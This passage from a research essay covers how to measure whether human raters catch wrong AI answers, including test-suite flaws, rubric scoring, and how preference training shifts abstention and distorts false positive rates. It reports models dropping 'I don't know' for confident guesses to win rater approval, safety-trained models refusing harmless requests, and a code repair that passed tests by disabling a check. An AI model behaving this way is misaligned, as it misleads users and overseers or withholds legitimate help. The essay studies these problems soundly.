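A repair that behaves differently isn't always wrong. The researchers inspected 77 of the divergent repairs and judged 22 certainly incorrect and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51, often a sign that the original request was vague. The share that is wrong could therefore be from 29% to 95%. One of the incorrect repairs was to a geometry program that wrongly reported imaginary coordinates in a certain mode. The repair switched off the check in that mode, which stopped the false reports but also let through coordinates that really were imaginary.

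In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote harder tests by creating plausible but faulty repairs and looking for inputs that exposed them. Of 11,041 repairs that had passed, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new tests. The leading system dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

Human reviewers reject even more of the code that passes tests. METR had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written changes without being told who or what had written them. The changes came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. After allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency, METR estimates that they would not merge about half of the changes that passed the tests. This study is weaker evidence of wrong code than the other two, because some rejections were for style and the models could not respond to comments as a human developer would.

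Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, are broken. Some have tests that miss incomplete repairs, and others have tests that require details missing from the instructions. Wu and colleagues note that the SWE-ABS team found 53 tasks whose new tests were tied to the developers' particular solution, and that the team revised or removed those tests before producing the main results.

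Both faults distort raters' measured performance. In the 200-program example, suppose 10 of the 100 programs that passed every test are wrong.

| | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 30/100 = 30% | 20/100 = 20% |
| True rates if raters rejected all 10 | 30/110 = 27% | 10/90 = 11% |
| True rates if raters approved all 10 | 40/110 = 36% | 20/90 = 22% |

In the second row, the study penalises raters for finding bugs that its tests missed. If the tests are too strict, a rater who approves a valid program that fails them appears to have missed an error. A study can estimate how common both problems are by giving untimed experts a sample of the programs where raters' judgments differed from the test results, along with some where they matched.

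### Prose answers with several parts

Written answers have no test suite, so someone has to decide what a complete answer contains. The key for the paracetamol question lists two requirements, and an answer must meet both. Other questions have no fixed list. For example, two people asked for traditional dishes that use a certain ingredient could each name three good ones and have none in common.

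*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) covers both strict and flexible lists in GAMUT, a benchmark of 1,813 questions about photographs, mostly taken with smart glasses. A strict list, such as a dish's core ingredients, becomes one check per item. A flexible list becomes a check such as "mention at least 2 of the following", with less important checks that reward further items. On average, a question has about 15 checks in three tiers of importance, which contribute 60%, 30% and 10% of the score.

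A language model gives each check one of four verdicts:

- Meets: the answer contains the required content.
- Partially meets: it is roughly right but imprecise, such as naming a plant's genus but not its species.
- Missing: it leaves the content out.
- Contradicts: it says something incompatible with the content.

With M, P, S and C as the numbers of these verdicts in the order above, the score for a tier is

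s = (M + λP + μC) / (M + P + S + |μ|C), where λ = 0.5 and μ = −2.

A contradiction therefore subtracts two points and counts as two checks in the denominator. If we treat the daily limit and the interval as equally important checks, the paracetamol answers score as follows.

| Answer | Verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "4 grams, at least four hours apart" | 2 met | 2/2 = 1 |
| "4 grams" | 1 met, 1 missing | 1/2 = 0.5 |
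| "I don't know" | 2 missing | 0/2 = 0 |
| "4 grams, at least one hour apart" | 1 met, 1 contradicted | (1 − 2)/(1 + 2) = −0.33 |

All-or-nothing coding would treat the last three alike. GAMUT's formula scores the answer with the wrong interval below an abstention, which seems right for a question about safety. Once an answer gives the limit, adding an interval raises the expected score only if the interval is more than 62.5% likely to be correct.

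Separating omissions from contradictions changes how models rank. Gemini 2.5 Pro met 52.1% of all checks and Claude Opus 4.8 met 45.3%, but Gemini contradicted 5.9% and Claude 2.6%. Claude had the higher GAMUT score, 53.1% to 51.8%. Omissions were much more common than contradictions for every model. The ranking was the same whether Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.8 judged the answers, but it depends on the values of λ and μ. Chen and colleagues chose −2 so that a cautious answer would score higher than a confidently wrong one, and a smaller penalty could have put Gemini ahead.

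GAMUT has no human raters, but its verdicts on answers would be useful in a rater study. A contradiction can mislead a rater directly, whereas an omission gives them nothing false to believe but may leave them thinking that the answer is complete. Researchers could show raters each claim in an answer, ask whether it is correct, and calculate the share of false claims that raters accept (the false positive rate). A rater who accepts the 4 grams and doubts the one-hour gap would then get credit for both judgements. This requires more questions per answer, and pointing to a claim may lead raters to check something they would otherwise have skimmed over.

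An answer can also be right for the wrong reasons. In their reading task, Wen and colleagues counted a correct choice as fully correct even when it was backed by invented quotations. This was consistent with asking raters only which option was right. If a study instead asks whether the whole reply is correct, a rater who rejects the reply because of invented quotations has judged well, but scoring only the choice would count that rejection as a false negative.

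Suppose 100 replies choose the right option, 30 of them with invented evidence, and raters reject 15 of those 30 and 5 of the other 70. If only the choice counts, the false negative rate is 20%. If invented evidence makes a reply incorrect, the rate is 5/70, or 7%, and the 15 replies with invented evidence that raters approved become undetected errors. A study that marks the choice and the argument separately can report both results. GAMUT's checks would not be enough for this because they test for content that a good answer should contain, so a false claim about anything else, such as an extra dish that doesn't use the ingredient, does not affect the score.

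## How a change in willingness to answer shifts the rates

Preference training can change how often a model answers as well as how convincing its answers are. A change in how often it answers can raise or lower the false positive rate even if raters judge each kind of reply as they did before.

### The same raters and more wrong answers

In the 200-question example, training turned 35 of the 40 abstentions into wrong answers, so the model now gives 100 correct answers and 95 wrong ones and abstains 5 times. If the raters still approve 80% of correct answers, 40% of wrong answers and no abstentions, they now approve 38 wrong answers instead of 24.

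| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Approval out of all replies | 104/200 = 52% | 118/200 = 59% |
| Accuracy out of all questions | 100/200 = 50% | 100/200 = 50% |
| False positive rate, binary coding | 24/100 = 24% | 38/100 = 38% |
| False positive rate, attempted-only coding | 24/60 = 40% | 38/95 = 40% |
| Undetected errors per question | 24/200 = 12% | 38/200 = 19% |

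Raters are no more likely to believe a wrong answer after training than before. With binary coding, however, approval and the false positive rate both rise while accuracy stays the same, as they would if the model had become more convincing. They rise because binary coding counts abstentions as errors, even though no rater would take one for an answer, and training removed 35 of them. Attempted-only coding correctly gives a false positive rate of 40% both before and after training. Counting abstentions as errors also explains why binary coding gave such different rates for gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini.

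If researchers group abstentions with correct answers as acceptable, the false positive rate stays at 40%, but the false negative rate falls from 60/140 (42.9%) to 25/105 (23.8%). This drop occurs only because raters had fewer abstentions to reject, but it makes raters look much better at recognising good answers.

### Training that makes a model more cautious

If training took the model from 95 wrong answers and 5 abstentions to 60 wrong answers and 40 abstentions, the binary false positive rate would fall from 38% to 24%. A paper could report that training had made errors easier to catch, although raters still believed 40% of the wrong answers.

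Some training makes models abstain more often. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for systems that answer from retrieved documents, tested two models that developers had trained with preference data to abstain when the documents didn't contain the answer. Accuracy fell from 49.1% to 22.7% for one model and from 57.9% to 24.5% for the other, largely because they abstained on answerable questions that other models got right. *DeclineCraft* concludes that this kind of training moves a model along the trade-off between attempting answerable questions and abstaining on unanswerable ones, without improving the trade-off. In a rater study, binary coding would count all the extra abstentions as errors the raters caught.

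Hedging needs separate treatment. Suppose the model still gives 95 wrong answers after training, but 35 now carry such heavy caveats that raters believe none of them, and raters still approve 24 of the other 60. The false positive rate is 24/60, or 40%, if coders count the 35 hedges as abstentions, and 24/95, or 25%, if they count them as wrong answers. The second figure reflects a real change, because raters saw wrong answers to the same questions and stopped believing some of them.

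### When the new answers are harder to check

Attempted-only coding removes dilution, but the rate still depends on which questions the model attempts. A model may abstain mostly on obscure questions, which raters may also know less about. Suppose raters approve 21 (60%) of the 35 new wrong answers and still approve 24 (40%) of the 60 earlier ones. The attempted-only false positive rate rises from 40% to 45/95, or 47.4%, although the raters' approvals on the original 60 questions haven't changed.

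| Questions | Number | Approved before | Approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong both times | 60 | 40% | 40% |
| Abstention, then wrong answer | 35 | 0% | 60% |
| Abstention both times | 5 | 0% | 0% |

Each false positive rate is a weighted average of the approval rates in this table, and the two codings use different weights. Binary coding gives every row its share of the 100 questions:

- before training, 0.60 × 40% + 0.35 × 0% + 0.05 × 0% = 24%
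- after training, 0.60 × 40% + 0.35 × 60% + 0.05 × 0% = 45%.

Attempted-only coding gives weight only to wrong answers. Before training, all the weight is on the first row, so the rate is 40%. After training, the rate is

(60/95) × 40% + (35/95) × 60% = 47.4%.

The binary rate has risen by 21 points. Dilution accounts for 14 of those points, which is how much the rate would have risen if raters had approved the new wrong answers at the old rate of 40%. The other 7 points come from selection, because raters approve the new wrong answers more often than the old ones.

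Selection can also hide a real change. Suppose that training does make errors more convincing, so that raters now approve 30 of the original 60 wrong answers instead of 24. Suppose also that the 35 new wrong answers are wild guesses, and raters approve only 7 of them. The attempted-only rate is then 37/95, or 38.9%. This is slightly below the earlier 40%, although raters approve errors on the original questions 10 percentage points more often.

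### Comparing questions that were wrong both times

Wen and colleagues restricted the false positive rate to questions that both versions got wrong. If abstentions count as wrong, all 100 questions in the table meet that condition, so the rate still rises from 24% to 45%.

The comparison needs questions on which the model gave a committed wrong answer both times. In the example there are 60, and raters approve 40% of the answers before and after training. The change in how convincing the errors are is

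approval rate after − approval rate before,

calculated over those questions alone.

This comparison can be affected by a change in which wrong answer the model gives. On an open question, a model that said "5 grams" before training may say "40 grams" afterwards, which is easier to reject. Researchers can check whether the result holds on questions where both versions gave the same wrong answer. Hedging can also affect the comparison. If training removed the caveats from some wrong answers, a subset limited to questions where both versions committed to an answer would exclude those cases, and with them one way the model became more convincing. A second subset could include hedged wrong answers.

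Statisticians call this problem conditioning on an outcome of treatment. Here the treatment is preference training, and whether the model answers a question is one of its outcomes. *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* describes the same problem in a trial that measures patients' quality of life a year after they enrol. Patients who have died have no quality of life to measure. If a treatment keeps frail patients alive, average quality of life may be lower among treated survivors than among untreated survivors, even if the treatment made nobody's life worse. Similarly, an abstention gives raters no answer to believe or doubt, and training may lead the model to start answering questions on which errors are harder to spot.

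Frangakis and Rubin introduced a solution called principal stratification, which *Informed decision‐making* explains. The method groups people by the outcome they would have under each treatment. For example, *Estimating the palliative effect of percutaneous endoscopic gastrostomy in an observational registry* groups patients by whether they would survive with a feeding tube and whether they would survive without one, then estimates the tube's effect among those who would survive either way. The treatment a patient receives doesn't change their group, so the group can be used like a characteristic measured at the start. The questions that get a committed wrong answer both times correspond to the patients who would survive either way.

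Researchers running a rater study can put every question to both versions of the model and see which ones both answer. In a medical trial, researchers observe only one of a patient's two possible outcomes, so they need strong assumptions to work out which group each patient belongs to. If the model's replies vary at random, it may answer a question once and abstain the next time, so chance partly determines which questions both versions answer. Repeating some questions would show how much this matters.

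*Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* cites another objection, that nobody can observe these groups when choosing a treatment. Similarly, a user with a question can't know whether both versions of a model would get it wrong. The subset therefore shows whether errors have become more convincing, but not how often the new version will mislead users.

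### More believed errors are still a harm

One could object to calling the rise from 24% to 38% an artefact, because undetected errors rose from 12% to 19% of questions. Users now believe a wrong answer on 14 more questions out of 200. A carer who would have read "I don't know" now reads a wrong dose and believes it, and it makes no difference to the carer whether the model's errors have become more convincing or just more common.

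If preference training removed a model's abstentions because raters dislike them, then replacing "I don't know" with a guess is one way the model can gain their approval without improving. A study of whether training made a model better or only more convincing should report any such shift from abstaining to guessing.

But this is a reason to report undetected errors per question, not to treat the binary false positive rate as evidence of persuasion. The two are related by

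binary false positive rate = undetected errors per question / (1 − accuracy),

where accuracy is out of all questions. They rise in proportion here because accuracy stayed at 50%. Suppose instead that training had turned the same 35 abstentions into correct answers. The model would then give 135 correct answers and 60 wrong ones and abstain 5 times. Raters would still approve 24 wrong answers, so undetected errors would stay at 12%, but the binary false positive rate would rise to 24/65, or 37%. The model would have improved on 35 questions and got worse on none, and the binary rate would look almost as bad as in the original example.

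The right fix also depends on the cause. If a model gives more wrong answers because it has stopped abstaining, teaching it to abstain on those questions again would remove the extra undetected errors. That would not help with questions the model already answered wrongly before training and now answers wrongly but more persuasively. For those, raters may need more time or better tools, or the developer may need a different reward.

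### Which way training moves abstention

Training has made models abstain more in some cases and less in others, depending on the reward, the model and the questions. RLHF greatly reduced admissions of ignorance in the shopping-assistant test by Liang and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues found less avoidance in models that developers had shaped up with methods such as fine-tuning and human feedback.

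Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with false premises or missing information. They compared successive versions of Tülu 3, an open family of models built on Llama 3.1. The table shows how often each version abstained when it should have.

| Stage | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
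|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 44% | 49% |
| After training on example answers | 43% | 57% |
| After preference training | 53% | 67% |
| After training on tasks with checkable answers | 51% | 66% |

Preference training raised abstention by 10 points in both model sizes. Some of this may be hedging, because the study's definition of abstention includes caveats and partial answers. The automatic judge that identified abstentions also matched human labels only 88% of the time. On questions with missing context, though, the smaller model abstained less after training than the base model had.

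Rater studies mostly use answerable questions, and the same preference training seems to have had little effect on how often models abstain from these. Moon tested the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 models on answerable trivia questions, with a prompt telling them to abstain if they were less than 75% sure. They abstained on 5% of questions before preference training and 6% after it. Two of the other three model families also changed by no more than 5 points, but OLMo 3 rose from 48% to 70%. Results on unanswerable questions are therefore a poor guide to how much dilution to expect in a rater study.

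Preference training can also affect similar models very differently. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) applied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preferred responses without a separate reward model, to three models that answer questions about images. After training, the models refused 31%, 40% and 89% of the time in the same test condition. Another preference method produced comparatively small changes in all three.

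Training that rewards correct answers tends to reduce abstention. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers and none for "I don't know". One model's refusal rate on unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%. When 10% of the training problems were unanswerable and "I don't know" earned the reward on those, the model refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems after training. Its accuracy on a set of answerable school problems was 85%, compared with 90% when the training included no unanswerable problems. Adding unanswerable problems to the training did little for the smallest model, which refused only 4% of the unanswerable word problems.

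Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar pattern in two models trained to reason at length, which abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. In contrast, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports that a fixed reward of 0.05 for refusing led one model to refuse 99.9% of the time. These rewards were based on checkable answers or fixed rules, not human preferences, so the results are only indirect evidence about preference training, but they show that a small change in the reward can strongly affect abstention.

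Safety training also makes models refuse some harmless requests. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The two larger models then resisted more than 90% of harmful requests, but the refusal rate for harmless requests that sounded alarming, such as how to "kill" a Python process, passed 20%. Partway through training, one model's estimated probability of refusing even ordinary requests reached about 10%. The researchers used example answers rather than preferences, but they note that RLHF can cause the same problem. In a rater study, such refusals might be concentrated in certain subjects, such as medicine, where a question about the highest safe dose of paracetamol could sound like one about an overdose.

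Some evidence suggests that willingness to answer can change separately from knowledge. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured whether ten models were leaning towards answering or abstaining before they produced the first word. The models leaned towards answering on 27% of unanswerable questions (range 11% to 41%). The researchers traced the decision to a small part of each model, typically about 5% of the components they examined. Strengthening the components that favour answering almost eliminated abstentions on answerable questions, but strengthening those that favour abstaining hardly reduced answers to unanswerable ones. The study didn't compare models before and after training, but it suggests that pushing a model towards answering may be easier than pushing it towards abstaining.

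### When a program decides what to withhold

Some systems withhold an answer when the model's internal confidence is low. Training can change which answers these systems release, even if the model never writes "I don't know". *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their trained versions on about 22,000 factual questions. After training, wrong answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 95% were 10 to 35 times as common. This is the probability of the words in the answer, not any confidence the model states to the user.

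A program that released only answers above this 95% threshold would have released 11% of the base Mistral-7B model's answers, and about 4% of those would have been wrong. It would have released 25% of the trained version's answers, and a quarter of those would have been wrong. Raters would see many more errors after training, and the answers they rated would cover a different set of questions. The trained models were trained on example answers as well as preferences, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. But in one model family with separate checkpoints for each training stage, confident errors became more common at each stage.

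Li, Du and colleagues (2026) show in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* that training can also change which answers a program would withhold. They compared versions of one model on mathematics problems and checked whether its confidence before any reasoning was higher on the problems it went on to solve. A score of 1 means that confidence separates solved from unsolved problems perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The average score fell from 0.594 for the original model to 0.320 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers, so the trained model was usually more confident about the problems it failed. A program that withheld low-confidence answers would therefore tend to release the wrong ones.

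The same model's confidence was useful once it had finished reasoning. A majority vote among the most confident tenth of its solutions raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%. Researchers who use a confidence threshold in a rater study therefore need to measure confidence at the same point in the model's reasoning before and after training, and check which questions each version answers.

### How many questions the comparison needs

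Comparing only the questions that got a committed wrong answer both before and after training removes dilution and most of the selection effect, but there may be few of them. With 60 such questions, one independent verdict on each answer and approval around 40%, the change in the false positive rate has a margin of error of about ±18 percentage points. A margin of ±10 points requires about 185 such questions. If they make up 30% of all questions, as in the example, the study needs more than 600 questions in total. Fewer could be enough if verdicts on the same question tend to agree before and after training.

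The subset also excludes the 35 questions on which the model stopped abstaining and gave a wrong answer. Raters approved 60% of those answers, but the untrained model gave no answers to compare them with. These questions may be harder for raters to judge, or training may have made the answers more convincing. If the untrained model had answered all 35 incorrectly, raters could have approved anywhere from none to all of those answers, so its false positive rate over the 95 questions would have been between 24/95 (25%) and 59/95 (62%). The trained model's 47.4% is well inside that range.

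### Asking for a best guess

To narrow the range, researchers can ask the untrained model for its best guess whenever it abstains, and have raters judge the guesses. If all 35 guesses are wrong and raters approve 21 of them, the questions are harder to judge, because raters approve the trained model's answers no more often than the guesses. If raters approve only 14, the untrained model's false positive rate is 38/95, or 40%, and training seems to have made the answers more convincing.

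A forced guess may differ from the answer the model would otherwise have given. Moon also prompted the models never to abstain, and they answered between 35% and 61% of questions correctly, depending on the version. Some answers changed from one prompt to the other. Moon used the forced answers to estimate how many more correct answers the models withheld than they would have if they had abstained based on a confidence signal. The main estimate was about 7 more per 100 abstentions, but it ranged from 1 to 15 depending on how the analysis handled the changed answers.

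Raters may trust an answer less if it begins "If I had to guess", so researchers should remove such openings or add them to both versions' answers. A model that refused on safety grounds may also refuse to guess. For these reasons, the guesses work best as a supplement to comparing the two versions on questions that both answered incorrectly.

### Fixing the coding rules in advance

Moon wrote down the hypotheses and tests before the main run, logged later changes and had an outside service timestamp the plan before any grading. Even so, two of the hypotheses came out differently under a second grader that used simple text rules. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* codes mixed responses separately from clean refusals, and all its main findings about training held when the analysis left out the mixed responses.

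Choosing a misleading measure in advance doesn't make it accurate. In the 200-question example, researchers who had planned to use binary coding would still report a rise from 24% to 38%. The plan should therefore name the questions answered wrongly both times as the main test of persuasion, and undetected errors per question as the main measure of harm.

### Bounds for ambiguous replies

Even with good rules, coders may fail to agree on whether some replies are wrong answers or abstentions. Researchers can then report a range of false positive rates, as they can for unsure verdicts. Suppose raters approve 24 of a model's 60 clearly wrong answers and 12 of its 20 ambiguous replies.

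| Ambiguous replies counted as wrong answers | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| None | 24/60 = 40% |
| All 20 | 36/80 = 45% |
| Only the 8 that raters did not approve | 24/68 = 35.3% |
| Only the 12 that raters approved | 36/72 = 50% |

The rate is 45% if all the ambiguous replies count as wrong answers and 40% if none do, but it can fall outside those figures if only some do. It is lowest, at 35.3%, if only the unapproved ones count, and highest, at 50%, if only the approved ones do. The true rate for these replies must lie between these two extremes. Coders who don't know the raters' verdicts are unlikely to produce either extreme, so the range is probably wider than necessary.

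Researchers can calculate the same range for the trained model. Suppose it gives 90 clearly wrong answers, of which raters approve 50, and 6 ambiguous replies, of which they approve 3. Its range is from 50/93 (53.8%) to 53/93 (57.0%). This is entirely above the untrained model's range, so the rate rose however coders classify the ambiguous replies. If raters had approved only 40 of the 90 clearly wrong answers, the range would be 43.0% to 46.2%, and whether the rate rose or fell would depend on how coders classified the ambiguous replies.

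These bounds allow only for doubt about how to classify replies. They don't correct for selection, so researchers should also calculate them for the questions answered wrongly both times. They also leave out chance variation, which adds about 11 or 12 points each way to a rate based on 60 to 80 wrong answers.
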